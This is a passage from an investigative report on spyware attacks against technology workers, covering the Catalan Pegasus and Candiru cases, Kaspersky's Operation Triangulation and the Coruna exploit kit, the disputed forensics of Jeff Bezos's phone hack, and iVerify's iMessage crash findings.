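| Pau Escrich | Co-founder of Vocdoni; chief technology officer of Aragon Labs | One attempt | Attempts by email |
| Xavier Vives | Co-founder of Vocdoni | None reported | Attempts by email |
| Elies Campo | Adviser to Vocdoni; formerly in business development at Telegram | None reported | Attempt by email |

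Baylina's case is the best documented of the developers'. Polygon runs a system that speeds up transactions on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, and Baylina had also built a widely used set of privacy tools. Pegasus infected his phone at least eight times between October 2019 and July 2020. (The job titles are those of April 2022, when Citizen Lab published its findings, so they do not show where he or the others worked during the attacks.)

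The operators knew a lot about him. One text message imitated a boarding pass for a Swiss flight he had booked, so they may have seen the airline's passenger records. Another, supposedly from a Spanish government office, contained part of his tax identification number. The false vaccination text that Seaford received in Greece about a year later used the same kind of private detail.

Escrich and Vives received an email in February 2020 with the Spanish government's emblem and a link to advice about Covid-19. Escrich also received one offering tickets to the Mobile World Congress, the phone industry's trade fair in Barcelona. Clicking either link would have infected the computer with Candiru's spyware, which can copy files, read messages saved in the desktop version of Signal and send messages from the victim's own accounts. Citizen Lab classes the targeting of Escrich, Vives and Campo as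 confirmed.

Campo was in the United States when he received his email. It appeared to be a warning from Barcelona's company registry that a firm with a name similar to his company's had been registered in Panama, and it included correct details about his company. His phone had an American SIM card, and Citizen Lab found no sign of Pegasus on it, which is consistent with the reported ban on targeting American numbers. But on the day he flew back to Spain, the operators targeted both his parents, physicians with Spanish phone numbers and no political activity. Pegasus infected his father's hospital-issued phone. An employer that protects only its employees' devices would miss an attack on their relatives.

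### Whether politics or their work made them targets

The same customer's other targets suggest a political motive. Citizen Lab traced the text messages to seven Pegasus web domains and linked six of them to a single customer, which mainly targeted the independence movement. Some of Baylina's infections also share approximate dates with those of people in the movement, so the operators were probably working through one list of targets. Elisenda Paluzie, president of another large independence organisation, the Assemblea Nacional Catalana, was infected around 29 October 2019, and Jordi Bosch, an Òmnium board member, around 11 July 2020.

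Nothing suggests that the operators were interested in Polygon or Telegram. None of the other named victims worked for either company, and the bait was mostly about flights, taxes, parcels and news. The exceptions were the Pegasus text to Baylina and the email to Escrich, which were both about the trade fair. These messages show that the operators knew what sort of work the two men did, but a phone engineer in Barcelona would probably open a message about that fair whatever the sender's aim.

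Escrich and Vives were probably targeted for their voting software, but only because independence groups used it. An agency that wanted to know how those groups organised themselves would have good reason to watch the people who ran their online votes. An infection attempt against Paluzie in June 2020 gives some sign of such an interest, because it came just as online voting began in an election in which she was a candidate. Baylina's and Campo's advisory roles and their place in the same circle explain their selection better than their main jobs do. Matamala was not a developer, and politics alone could account for his selection, since his bookshop and foundation promote the Catalan language and culture.

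Another possible reason is the protests that followed the Spanish Supreme Court's sentencing of independence leaders on 14 October 2019. Citizen Lab describes Tsunami Democràtic, a group that called for civil disobedience, as technically skilled, so a security service might have taken an interest in programmers. Baylina's first known infection came 15 days after the sentences. However, Citizen Lab does not connect any of the five with the group, and Matamala's infections had begun in August.

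Citizen Lab argues that the circumstances point strongly to the Spanish authorities, though it does not conclusively name the customer. The targets and timing matched the authorities' interests, the bait contained government identification numbers, and Spain's intelligence service was reportedly an NSO customer. A foreign agency would also have taken a large diplomatic risk by running such an operation inside Spain for years while impersonating Spanish offices.

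### How Kaspersky caught the attack on its own staff

At the beginning of 2023, Kaspersky's monitoring system detected odd traffic from iPhones on the office Wi-Fi at its Moscow headquarters. Each phone contacted Apple's iMessage servers and downloaded a few kilobytes. It then exchanged data with an unfamiliar server for less than a minute before starting a longer session with one of five other servers. The traffic was encrypted, so Kaspersky could see the pattern but not the contents. The activity stopped when a phone restarted.

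The investigators assumed that the attackers could hear them through their phones and read their messages, so they met in person, with the phones in airplane mode and sometimes in bags that block radio signals. The tools for making a full copy of an iPhone did not work on current models, so they searched backups instead. In them, they found that BackupAgent, a program Apple had retired years earlier, had been sending and receiving data. Seconds before, something had changed an empty folder for message attachments, as though a file had arrived and disappeared. They used these traces to build a scanner, which the company released for free.

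To get the spyware, the investigators had to let the attackers return, so they routed the traffic of previously infected phones through their own server and waited. When a new infection began, they altered the attack code on its way to the phone so that it used encryption keys they knew. The malicious attachment was harder to obtain because the spyware deleted it. They corrupted a few bytes of the download so that the attack failed and the phone kept the key needed to decrypt the file.

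After several months they had recovered the whole attack chain. It was zero-click, starting with an iMessage attachment that the owner never saw, and it used four zero-days, which Apple has since fixed. One of the zero-days used an obscure iPhone hardware feature, according to The Record's *Spyware attack chain used previously unknown iPhone hardware feature, report says*. Before installing the implant, the attackers ran two programs that collected details of the phone, partly to find out whether it belonged to a researcher who might catch them. One of the programs also deleted crash logs and removed traces of the message.

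### What the attackers took, and from whom

The implant could download modules to collect particular kinds of data. One recorded the microphone, by default for three hours at a time, and operators could set it to stop when the owner turned on the screen. Others copied saved passwords, WhatsApp, Telegram and SMS messages, and information about photos, including text visible in them. A location module used mobile phone mast data when GPS was unavailable. Kaspersky found these capabilities in the recovered code but has not reported which conversations or documents the attackers obtained.

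In *A matter of triangulation*, the company's chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky (2023), put the number of infected phones at "several dozen" and said they belonged to middle and top managers. The company has given no exact figure. Kaspersky's *Connecting the Dots* (2023) adds that researchers were also infected, and that the affected staff worked in Russia, Europe, the Middle East, Turkey and Africa. In its first technical report, Kaspersky (2023) dated the oldest traces of the campaign to 2019 and said the attack was still going on in June 2023, so the spyware may have been on managers' phones for up to four years.

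Eugene Kaspersky was confident that his company was not the main target. Some people outside the company confirmed infections after it published its scanner and invited others to come forward. But the proportion of victims who worked for Kaspersky is unknown, because nobody knows the total number of victims and the company found the most cases on its own network, where it could inspect the traffic.

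Their absolute number is more informative. An agency spying on prominent Russians might have infected one or two Kaspersky managers by chance, but is unlikely to have infected several dozen managers and researchers that way, some of them outside Russia. *U.S. intelligence hacked thousands of iPhones belonging to Russians and diplomats* (Turton and Rudnitsky, 2023) cites Patrick Wardle, a former employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA), as saying that anyone attacking Kaspersky would have to expect to be caught eventually. These attackers lost four zero-days when they were caught. They presumably thought that access to the company justified this considerable risk, which makes the evidence that the victims were targeted for their jobs much stronger here than in the cases of Seaford and the Catalan developers.

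The attackers' aim in targeting Kaspersky can only be inferred. The company investigates hacking by governments, so an intelligence agency could have learned from its researchers' messages which of the agency's operations they had discovered. The attackers may also have been interested in Kaspersky's software, which ran on hundreds of millions of devices. The United States had banned the software from federal systems in 2017 over fears of espionage, and a foreign agency might have wanted to know about the company's relations with the Russian state. The published evidence does not favour any of these explanations.

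### The accusation against the United States and the question of a vendor

On the day Kaspersky disclosed the attack, Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) accused American intelligence of hacking several thousand iPhones. It claimed that some of the phones used SIM cards registered to diplomats in Russia from NATO countries, Israel and China, and that Apple worked closely with the NSA. Apple denied ever having helped a government break into iPhones, and the NSA declined to comment. The FSB gave few details, and Turton and Rudnitsky could not confirm its allegations.

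A Kaspersky spokesman said the Russian authorities had indicated that the two sets of attacks were connected. Kaspersky itself has not accused anybody. BGR's *Most Sophisticated iPhone Attack Ever Used A Hidden Hardware Feature* quotes its researcher Boris Larin as saying that the company could not conclusively attribute the attack to any known group. The attack's sophistication and choice of target fit an American agency but could also fit several others, and the FSB had an obvious interest in making this accusation during the war in Ukraine.

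Nobody has shown that a commercial vendor was behind the campaign Kaspersky named Operation Triangulation, so it may not be a case of mercenary spyware. It belongs here mainly because few other phone attacks on a technology company's staff are documented so thoroughly. But evidence from 2026 connects its code with the commercial market.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (March 2026) described a kit of 23 iPhone exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). Google first captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using it. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group deployed it through hacked Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it to steal cryptocurrency. Two of the exploits relied on flaws that the Triangulation attackers had used as zero-days.

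That overlap proved little, because Kaspersky had published details of the flaws and anyone could have written new exploits for them. Kaspersky then examined the code, and its *Coruna* (2026) concludes that one of the kit's five exploits for the kernel, the core of the phone's operating system, is an updated version of the one used in Triangulation. The other four come from the same source code, and the developers wrote two of them after Kaspersky exposed the campaign. Kaspersky (2026) is confident that a single author wrote the kernel exploits in both the kit and Triangulation.

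This is good evidence of common authorship, but it does not identify the author or the operator. A vendor might have written the original code and sold it to the Triangulation attackers. Alternatively, a government agency or its contractor might have written it and the vendor obtained it later, or both might have bought it from the same outside developer. Google does not know how the kit passed from one user to the next. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the mobile security company iVerify saw similarities between the kit and earlier tools built by groups affiliated with the US government, which gives the American explanation a little more support. But iVerify also described Coruna as an example of capabilities spreading from commercial vendors to governments and criminals.

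Whoever wrote the tools, a surveillance company's customer had a later version of them within two years of Kaspersky's disclosure. A technology company therefore can't safely assume that only a few intelligence agencies could attack its staff this way.

### How well others have checked the findings

Citizen Lab's examiners mostly looked for traces of the attacks months or years later. Their tools were much better for iPhones than for Android phones, and some targets had replaced their devices. As a result, 12 Pegasus targets have no confirmed infection, and the investigators probably never found many other targets.

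Matamala's computer was an exception. As in Kaspersky's case, investigators recovered the spyware itself as well as its traces, because somebody was watching the network while it was running. Citizen Lab noticed live Candiru traffic on a network shared by Catalan universities, and technicians traced it to the University of Girona. Matamala's colleagues called him into the hallway on a pretext, away from the infected machine, and told him there. With his consent, the examiners extracted the spyware. Microsoft used the traces to discover more than 100 other victims in ten countries, and fixed two Windows zero-days.

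The Catalan findings have drawn more criticism. Olivas Osuna (2023), in *The Pegasus spyware scandal*, alleges serious methodological problems in Citizen Lab's work. One legitimate concern is that Campo, a target, helped organise contact with other victims, became a fellow at Citizen Lab and is named as an author. Citizen Lab disclosed this in a footnote. It also corrected a clerical error in December 2022, after attributing another person's results to a member of the European Parliament with the same initials.

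These are reasons to want outside checks, and some exist. Amnesty's Security Lab used its own method to examine data from four of the Pegasus victims and confirmed all four infections. None of the four belonged to the voting software group, so the check supports Citizen Lab's method in general but not Baylina's eight infections in particular. Microsoft's work on the sample from Matamala's computer supports the Candiru findings. Campo's involvement matters most for his own case, where the claim is limited to an email with a link to a domain that Citizen Lab had tied to Candiru's servers.

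Kaspersky has a conflict of interest too, as the victim, the investigator and a seller of security products. Eugene Kaspersky used the announcement to criticise Apple's closed system. But Apple fixed the flaws Kaspersky reported, and Google later found exploits for two of them in Coruna, so there is little doubt that the attack was real. Kaspersky is still the only source for the number of infected employees and their positions. The Catalan evidence gives a better indication of who was responsible, because Pegasus is a known product whose maker says it sells only to governments.

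No public case from 2025 or 2026 appears to offer equally strong proof of an attack on a technology company's employee. Google did not identify the people whom the surveillance company's customer attacked with Coruna, and the criminals who later used it infected visitors to their websites regardless of where they worked. Apple has warned an exploit developer of an attack, but that warning alone does not meet the standard.

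## The disputed hack of Jeff Bezos's phone

Jeff Bezos is the best-known technology executive in any of these cases, and his case is one of the hardest to assess. In 2019 he was running Amazon and owned the Washington Post. Investigators he hired concluded that year that someone had probably hacked his iPhone X through a video sent in 2018 from the WhatsApp account of Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince. They found no spyware on the phone. Their technical evidence was a jump in the amount of data leaving it, and several specialists who read the findings in January 2020 thought the investigators had not run the most important tests.

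### From the dinner to the UN statement

Bezos met the crown prince at a small dinner in Los Angeles on 4 April 2018, where they exchanged phone numbers. On 1 May, Bezos received a video from the prince's account. These dates come from a timeline in the United Nations' *Analysis of the Evidence of Surveillance of Mr. Bezos’ personal phone* (2020), a pair of annexes to two UN experts' statement on the case.

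The Post was then publishing columns by Jamal Khashoggi, an exiled Saudi journalist who criticised the prince's rule. Saudi officials killed Khashoggi in Istanbul on 2 October 2018. Within two weeks, a campaign on Saudi social media was attacking Bezos as the newspaper's owner. In November, "Boycott Amazon" became the top hashtag on Saudi Twitter.

In January 2019 the National Enquirer, an American tabloid, revealed that Bezos was having an affair with Lauren Sanchez, a former television anchor, and printed texts between them. On 7 February he publicly accused the tabloid and its owner, American Media, of trying to blackmail him (GeekWire, *Bezos security chief says Saudi government hacked Amazon CEO’s phone*). His security consultant, Gavin de Becker, was already looking for the source of the leak. That month an unnamed intelligence official advised having the phone examined, according to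 Bajak's *What we know, and don't, about the alleged Bezos phone hack* (2020). Fortune (2020) reported that de Becker hired FTI Consulting, an American business advisory firm, on 24 February.

Five weeks later, on 30 March, de Becker wrote in the Daily Beast that his investigators and several experts had concluded "with high confidence" that the Saudis had access to the phone, according to TRT World's *Saudis gained 'access' to Amazon CEO Bezos' phone*. FTI's examiners were still trying to get a readable copy of the phone on 20 May, so de Becker must have based his confidence largely on other evidence. His inquiry had included interviews with current and former American Media executives and talks with Middle East experts and with cybersecurity officials who had tracked Saudi spyware, according to ThePrint. In its own report, dated November 2019, FTI claimed only "medium to high confidence".

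Bezos took the report to two UN special rapporteurs, Agnès Callamard, who covered extrajudicial killings and had investigated Khashoggi's death, and David Kaye, who covered freedom of expression. On 22 January 2020 they went public with the United Nations' *UN experts call for investigation into allegations that Saudi Crown Prince involved* (2020), which urged American and other authorities to investigate immediately. Special rapporteurs are unpaid independent experts, so their statement was not a finding by the UN itself. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, published FTI's report the same day.

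### How FTI reached its conclusion

The FTI team, led by former FBI investigator Anthony Ferrante, first looked at the video alone, then decided to copy and analyse the whole phone. Vice's *Here Is the Technical Report Suggesting Saudi Arabia’s Prince Hacked Jeff Bezos’* reports that Bezos's iTunes backups were encrypted and FTI didn't have the password. With permission, the examiners reset the phone's settings, which removed the password but left the files in place. They then copied the phone with equipment from Cellebrite, a maker of phone forensics tools.

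The investigators compared 350,579 file fingerprints with those of known malicious software and found no match. They searched 274,515 folders and file names and found no known iPhone hacking tool or sign of jailbreaking, which means removing Apple's built-in restrictions on the phone. They also recorded the phone's network traffic while it was locked, unlocked, idle and in simulated use. They collected 1,290 web addresses on 378 domains and picked 192 suspicious items to check by hand. They found no addresses or domains related to malicious traffic.

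The video appeared to be an Arabic promotional film about telecommunications, with images of the Saudi and Swedish flags. The examiners found no malicious code in it, but it had come through what they called an "encrypted downloader" on WhatsApp's server. They wrote that WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption made it impossible to tell whether the downloader had delivered anything besides the video.

Records on the phone showed that outgoing data rose sharply within hours of the video's arrival and stayed high for months. Advanced spyware can hide inside legitimate apps while it sends data out, and FTI cited Pegasus and Galileo, a product of the Italian vendor Hacking Team, as examples. FTI called such techniques a "very likely explanation" for the spikes but did not claim to know which product, if any, had been on the phone.

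FTI linked the hack to Saudi Arabia based on the account that sent the video and two later messages from that account that seemed to reveal private knowledge. It also drew on interviews and intelligence about Saud al-Qahtani, an adviser to the crown prince who was known to buy hacking tools for the state. FTI concluded that the attackers had used tools al-Qahtani obtained.

Apart from the rise in outgoing data, nothing FTI found in the phone's files or traffic suggests a hack.

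### The jump in outgoing data

In the six months before the video, the phone sent out an average of 430 kilobytes of data a day. Within hours of the video, that rose to 126 megabytes. The rapporteurs put the increase at 29,156 per cent. These figures give about 29,200 per cent, and the difference is due to rounding.

| Period | Outgoing data | Multiple of the baseline | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
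| Six months before the video | 430 KB a day | 1 | None |
| Within hours of the video | 126 MB | 293 | About 29,200% |
| Average over the following months | 101 MB a day | 235 | About 23,400% |
| Highest spike | 4.6 GB | About 10,700 | About 1.07 million % |

The rapporteurs' statement gives the highest spike as an increase of 106,032,045 per cent, which is about a hundred times too high. Somebody seems to have converted the ratio into a percentage twice. An increase of that size would be about 456 gigabytes (GB), more than the largest iPhone X can store. The error doesn't affect the underlying volumes, but it suggests that nobody checked the statement's most dramatic number before publication.

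The correct percentages are also less impressive than they look, because the baseline is only 430 KB, and a single photo can be larger than that. FTI called this baseline fairly typical of an iPhone, but Craig Williams of Cisco Talos, a security research group, said it was "less than the background traffic for most phones", according to CyberScoop's *The big questions from FTI's report on the Jeff Bezos hack*. Rob Graham, a security researcher, complained that the numbers next to some of FTI's graphs did not match the graphs.

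The baseline may be low because the figures cover only cellular data, as the United Nations annexes specify. A phone that is nearly always on Wi-Fi sends very little over the mobile network, however much it sends in total. Graham suggested this innocent explanation when the report came out, in comments that Tech Monitor quoted. If Bezos was sometimes away from Wi-Fi, his phone's uploads would go over the cellular network at those times, and the cellular count could rise enormously without any change in what the phone was sending.

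The outgoing data could also have increased for other ordinary reasons. Bezos might have started making video calls or using the phone as a hotspot for a laptop. A changed setting or an app update might have made his photo library start uploading to a cloud service over the mobile network. He might also have sent videos. Graham later used a 22 MB WhatsApp video as an example, and about six of that size would make up the first day's 126 MB. Bezos also sent Sanchez photographs during their relationship, which would have added to the outgoing data, although nobody has shown that he began doing so in May 2018.

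FTI tried to address such doubts by comparing Bezos's phone with five similar ones. Their outgoing data followed much the same pattern as his until the day of the video, then stayed far below it. This makes a general cause, such as an Apple software update, less likely, but it isn't evidence against causes particular to Bezos, such as a new habit, a trip or a changed setting.

The timing is the strongest part of FTI's evidence. A trip or a few videos would not keep traffic high for months, and a changed setting would have to coincide with the video's arrival. But the average of 101 MB a day is a poor guide to a typical day, because a few very heavy days might account for much of the total. If the 4.6 GB spike was a single day's traffic, it equals about 46 days at that average. Knowing which apps sent the data on those days would help to distinguish spyware from ordinary use. The annexes describe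 more than 6 GB as leaving through "exfiltration vectors", which presupposes that the data was stolen.

FTI also wrote that the phone's traffic never returned to the baseline. If spyware was still sending data when the examiners recorded the traffic in 2019, they had a good chance of detecting it, but they found nothing malicious. An implant might stop sending data in a laboratory. It might also have deleted itself earlier, but then something else was presumably keeping the traffic high.

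### The file FTI said it could not read

FTI could probably have decrypted the file. When someone sends a video on WhatsApp, the app encrypts it on the sender's phone with a random key and uploads the result to a WhatsApp server. It then sends the recipient a message containing the file's address and the key, and the recipient's phone uses them to download and decrypt the video. End-to-end encryption keeps the key from WhatsApp, but the recipient's phone must have it to play the video.

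Graham set out these steps on his blog, Errata Security (2020). He argued that FTI had invented the term "encrypted downloader" for what was simply the encrypted video. Such a file should be longer than the video only by a 10-byte check code and up to 15 bytes of padding, and in his own example the difference was 14 bytes. Comparing the two file sizes would therefore give a good idea of whether anything else had come with the video, though it could not rule out an exploit built into the video.

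The key is in WhatsApp's message database, which an ordinary iPhone backup includes. Graham wrote a short program that used the key to decrypt a video from a friend, and published the code so that others could repeat the test. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab had already named the database field that holds the key. His group had checked that the method worked on the kind of copy FTI had made, and he encouraged FTI to decrypt the file and see whether it was harmless. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told CyberScoop that the keys should be on the phone.

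Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, which owned WhatsApp, wrote that FTI potentially had "the murder weapon sitting right there" and hadn't worked out how to test it. He wondered how FTI had seen enough of the video to describe it but not enough to analyse it properly. He argued that if the video was used to hack the phone, the file had to contain the first-stage exploit, even if the rest of the spyware came from elsewhere.

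FTI said it could not decrypt the file because of WhatsApp's encryption, but an examiner who has the recipient's phone can generally decrypt such a file. The attackers might in theory have designed the file or its key to disappear, but FTI did not report a missing key. Facebook told the Associated Press that FTI had not asked WhatsApp for help.

*TLDR #1* (Fortuna, 2020) summarises an even simpler check that Marczak proposed. Copies of the same film were on Twitter, so FTI could have compared their digital fingerprints with that of the file on the phone. An exact match would show that Bezos had received an ordinary public clip, but a mismatch would prove little because apps often recompress videos when people share them.

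Graham went further than the other critics and accused FTI of avoiding decryption because a clean file would ruin its conclusion. He offered no evidence of this motive, and inexperience with WhatsApp would explain the omission just as well. He was right, though, that a clean file would ruin the conclusion, because no technical evidence would then connect a hack with the crown prince's account. Other evidence might still show that someone had hacked the phone.

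The rapporteurs pointed to a WhatsApp flaw, disclosed by Facebook in November 2019, that let attackers install malicious software by sending a specially built MP4 video. They wrote that Bezos had received exactly this kind of file. The flaw shows that such an attack was possible, but nobody had established that the video sent to Bezos was specially built, and MP4 is a common format for harmless videos.

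### Other missing tests, and the level of confidence

FTI had copied only part of the phone. Sarah Edwards, who teaches mobile forensics at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Vice that FTI's methods would have yielded about half of what the investigators needed. They would recover messages, photos and contacts, but not the core system files where a government's spyware would be. FTI knew this, since the last page of its report listed jailbreaking the phone to examine the root file system as a step still to be done. Graham noted in January 2020 that a publicly available jailbreak worked on the iPhone X. It is not publicly known whether FTI ever took that step.

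Edwards also said that good state-sponsored malware should never show up in a backup. That is a little too strong, because Kaspersky's investigators later found the first traces of the attack on their own staff in iPhone backups. FTI's copy of Bezos's phone might therefore contain evidence that its examiners did not recognise in 2019. But even a full examination might find nothing after a real attack. Will Strafach, an iPhone security specialist who thought FTI's work incomplete, told the Associated Press that elite attackers use malware that collects what they want and then erases itself.

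Critics of the report disagreed about how strong the evidence was. Graham saw nothing in the report to suggest a hack, only anomalies and unfinished forensics. Stamos thought it lacked conclusive proof but called the circumstantial evidence "reasonably compelling" and wanted more people to examine it. According to TRT World's *Bezos phone hack shows 'possible involvement' of Saudi prince*, the Financial Times saw the report and noted that FTI itself did not claim to have conclusive evidence.

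Even so, the technical evidence that FTI presented did not justify "medium to high confidence." An unexplained rise in cellular data and an unread file support a strong suspicion at most, particularly when the obvious next tests had not yet been done. FTI also relied on interviews and intelligence, some of which may have been stronger than outsiders can tell, but they can't give it weight without examining it.

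FTI has not answered the objections. Ferrante did not respond to the Associated Press, and the company said all its client work was confidential and that it would not confirm who its clients were. It again declined to comment when the Wall Street Journal revisited the case in 2021.

The rapporteurs were more cautious in their statement than in its second annex. In the statement, they wrote that the information "suggests the possible involvement" of the crown prince, and they described the surveillance as a concrete example of harm "if true". In the first annex, they acknowledged that the contents of the downloader could not be determined. But in the second, under 1 May 2018, they wrote that it was later established, "with reasonable certainty", that the downloader infected the phone with malicious code, which nobody could have established without reading the file. Kaye told the Associated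 Press that he had received FTI's report in November 2019, but neither rapporteur is known to have answered the technical objections in detail.

### The later messages and the Saudi motive

On 8 November 2018 the crown prince's account sent Bezos a photo of a woman who resembled Sanchez. The caption was a joke comparing an argument with a woman to a software licence agreement, which people end up accepting without reading. At the time Bezos and his wife were privately considering a divorce, and the affair was still secret. FTI took the message as a sign that the sender knew about Bezos's private life.

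That is possible, but the resemblance is a matter of opinion, and men send each other jokes like this without having read anyone's messages. Even if the prince knew about the affair, someone could have told him about it.

The second message, on 16 February 2019, told Bezos not to believe everything he heard. It came after a phone call in which advisers had briefed him on the Saudi online campaign against him, so FTI thought the sender might have known about the call. But the prince had reason to protest his innocence even if he had not been listening to Bezos's calls, because nine days earlier Bezos had raised the possibility of Saudi involvement when he published his accusations against American Media. Saudi Arabia's minister of state for foreign affairs also publicly denied any role in the Enquirer's story that month.

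The wider pattern of attacks is better evidence. According to the United Nations timeline, the Saudi Royal Guard acquired Pegasus in November 2017. In May and June 2018, attackers infected or targeted the phones of an Amnesty International official and three Saudi dissidents, two of whom were in frequent contact with Khashoggi. Saudi Arabia therefore had a suitable tool and was apparently using it against critics within weeks of the video. However, the method was different. In the entries that describe how the attackers reached these people, they used links, and no entry mentions a video file.

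If someone did hack Bezos's phone, they were probably interested in the Post rather than Amazon. The rapporteurs thought the purpose would have been to influence or silence the newspaper's reporting on Saudi Arabia, and the Saudi online campaign targeted Amazon mainly because its founder owned the paper. This would mean that Bezos was not targeted for his job at a technology company. According to Bajak, the prince had also attended gatherings with a number of other executives, but no comparable allegations about their phones followed.

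The rapporteurs also cited the case of two Twitter employees and a Saudi national whom American prosecutors charged in November 2019 with acting as illegal agents for Saudi Arabia. The prosecutors accused them of obtaining dissidents' private data from Twitter accounts and passing it to Saudi officials. One of the three had since left Twitter to work at Amazon. Recruiting an employee gives a government access to a company's records without a zero-day. Prosecutors had enough evidence to bring charges in the Twitter case, but nobody has brought charges over Bezos's phone.

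### How the Enquirer got its material

De Becker came to suspect the Saudis while searching for the source of the Enquirer's story, but there is now a simpler explanation for the leak. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2019 that the tabloid's publisher had paid Michael Sanchez, Lauren Sanchez's brother, $200,000 for sharing Bezos's secrets. It later reported that federal prosecutors had evidence that the texts came from Lauren Sanchez's phone, not Bezos's. Fox Business' *Jeff Bezos affair saga with National Enquirer reaches final chapter* reproduces the newspaper's fullest account, in which people familiar with the matter said prosecutors in Manhattan had determined that Michael Sanchez was the source of both the texts and the photos.

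Lauren Sanchez said that her brother, Michael, had secretly given the Enquirer her most personal information. James Robertson, an American Media executive, declared in court papers that Michael Sanchez was the only source for the article. Michael Sanchez disputes that and sued the Enquirer for defamation. In a July 2021 ruling, the court noted that the parties still disagreed about who first tipped off the tabloid and whether anyone else had supplied the explicit photos. Prosecutors investigating Bezos's extortion allegation closed their inquiry without bringing charges.

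If their account of the leak is right, it removes one reason for suspecting a hack. Spyware on Bezos's phone would have explained how the Enquirer got the private texts, but in their account the texts came from another source.

Michael Sanchez's sale of material to the Enquirer doesn't rule out a hack. The alleged attack took place eight months before the Enquirer's story and targeted Bezos's phone, whereas Sanchez got his material from his sister. A government could have copied Bezos's messages for its own use without giving them to a tabloid. Even de Becker wrote in March 2019 that it was unclear how much American Media knew, if anything, about Saudi access to the phone. Sanchez's role doesn't strengthen or weaken the evidence from the data records, the unread video or the Saudi interest in the Post.

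### The denials and the FBI's inquiry

The Saudi embassy in Washington called the hacking allegation "absurd" and joined the calls for an investigation. NSO "unequivocally" denied that anyone had used its technology against Bezos, and MIT Technology Review's *UN calls for investigation of Saudis allegedly hacking Jeff Bezos* quotes the company's warning that any suggestion it was involved was defamatory. NSO's stated ban on targeting American numbers would apply if Bezos's phone had an American number, but it would not rule out the use of another vendor's product, a possibility FTI had left open by mentioning Hacking Team.

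The FBI looked into the hack as part of a broader investigation of Saudi espionage, and Bezos met federal investigators at least once. Democratic senator Chris Murphy also asked the bureau and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to examine FTI's findings. People familiar with the inquiry told the Wall Street Journal that it was a low priority, partly because Bezos was neither a member of Congress nor a senior official, and that it had apparently not resolved what the Saudis did, if anything. Bostock (2021) summarised that account on 2 December 2021 in *The FBI still hasn't found proof that Saudi Arabia hacked Jeff Bezos*. The FBI never obtained the phone, so its lack of proof is hardly evidence against a hack.

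The same account contains one detail that supports the claim of a hack. In 2019 an official at the Manhattan US attorney's office warned Bezos's security team several times that there were security concerns about his phone and that he should stop using it. The office may have had information from intelligence sources, and so may the unnamed official who had recommended an examination that February. Or the prosecutors may have been acting on suspicions that de Becker's team had passed to them. Without the reasons behind them, the warnings are about as strong as evidence as a threat notification that outsiders cannot check.

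### What has changed since 2021

No new evidence about the phone itself appears to have come out. Kurir's *Video, princ i telefon najbogatijeg čoveka sveta*, a Serbian retelling, gives the same findings and denials and reports no conclusive proof.

Examiners have become better at finding old infections, though. In December 2021 Marczak reported evidence of Pegasus on the phone of Hanan Elatr, Khashoggi's wife. According to Citizen Lab's *A UAE Agency Put Pegasus Spyware on Phone of Jamal Khashoggi’s Wife* (2021), a United Arab Emirates agency had put the spyware there months before his murder, so the traces had survived for more than three years. Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) presents an updated check of the method for linking Pegasus attacks on different people to the same customer. If Bezos's phone contained Pegasus traces, examiners might be able to compare them with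 traces from the Saudi dissidents' phones and tell whether the same customer had targeted him and the dissidents.

The case is currently a suspected infection. The outgoing data and the unread file are indirect signs of an attack, which is more than a bare allegation, but neither matches a known spyware product. Decrypting the video file of 1 May 2018 and having independent examiners look for an exploit in it is the test most likely to change this classification. Finding one would make this a case of confirmed targeting and prove that the attack came from the crown prince's account, though somebody else might have been using it. Confirmed infection would also require traces of a known product, either in the full file system or in the copy FTI made in 2019. A harmless video would remove the only technical link to Saudi Arabia but leave the jump in outgoing data unexplained.

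## Phone scans and crash logs: iVerify's findings on executives and AI companies

iVerify, a company that sells phone security to businesses and the public, has records from tens of thousands of phones. FTI had five other phones for comparison when it checked whether the traffic from Jeff Bezos's phone was abnormal. iVerify has used its records to support two claims about people in business and technology. In February 2025 it reported finding Pegasus on the phones of business executives, based on traces of that known product. In June 2025 it reported that somebody had apparently tried to hack six iPhones through iMessage, and that people at AI companies were among the targets. This second claim rests mainly on a rare kind of crash, which Apple says was caused by an ordinary bug.

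### How the scans work

Phones give security software very little access, so a scanner works mostly from records that the phone creates. NowSecure, a company that tests mobile apps for security flaws, points out that monitoring tools get no administrator rights on a phone and that investigators often have to rely on crash logs, which an attacker can delete.

Users of iVerify's consumer app, which cost about a dollar in 2024, create a diagnostic file in a few steps that the company assesses within hours, according to The Record's *Pegasus spyware infections found on several private sector phones*. Consumers could do this once a month, while business customers had continuous scans, according to Tom's Guide's *I used iVerify’s $1 app to scan my iPhone*.

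iVerify looks for two kinds of evidence in these files. One is a signature, a trace that matches spyware the company already knows. The other is an anomaly, an event that is rare across its whole collection of phones. A signature can confirm an infection. An anomaly might be the first sign of an unknown attack, but it might also be an unusual fault, so somebody has to investigate it further.

### The nickname crashes

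In late 2024 iVerify's software flagged unusual crashes of imagent, the iPhone program that handles iMessage traffic. The company's technical paper, *What's in a (Nick)name*, draws on crash data collected from nearly 50,000 devices between April 2024 and January 2025. The crashes occurred on iOS versions 17.2.1 to 18.1.1, and all involved "nickname updates", which send contacts the name, photo and background that an iPhone owner has chosen to show in Messages.

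The flaw was in how the phone handled nickname updates, which it kept in tables in memory. One thread (a strand of a program that runs alongside others) read a table to pass its contents to other parts of the system, while another thread processed new updates. If an update arrived at the wrong moment, the second thread could change the table while the first was still reading it. The first thread might then try to use memory that the program had already released, and imagent would crash. Attackers can sometimes exploit this type of error by controlling what the released memory contains. Apple removed the flaw in iOS 18.3 by making the program pass on a fixed copy of each table.

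iVerify thinks an attacker could trigger the crash deliberately by sending many updates in quick succession. That could provide one step of a zero-click attack, but the paper leaves large gaps. The attacker would probably need a second flaw to find the right place in memory. The researchers reproduced the sequence of function calls that precedes the crash, using a Mac, but they do not report producing the crash itself. They also write that an attacker would need only the target's phone number or Apple ID, yet in their tests they could send an update only after the two parties had been in contact.

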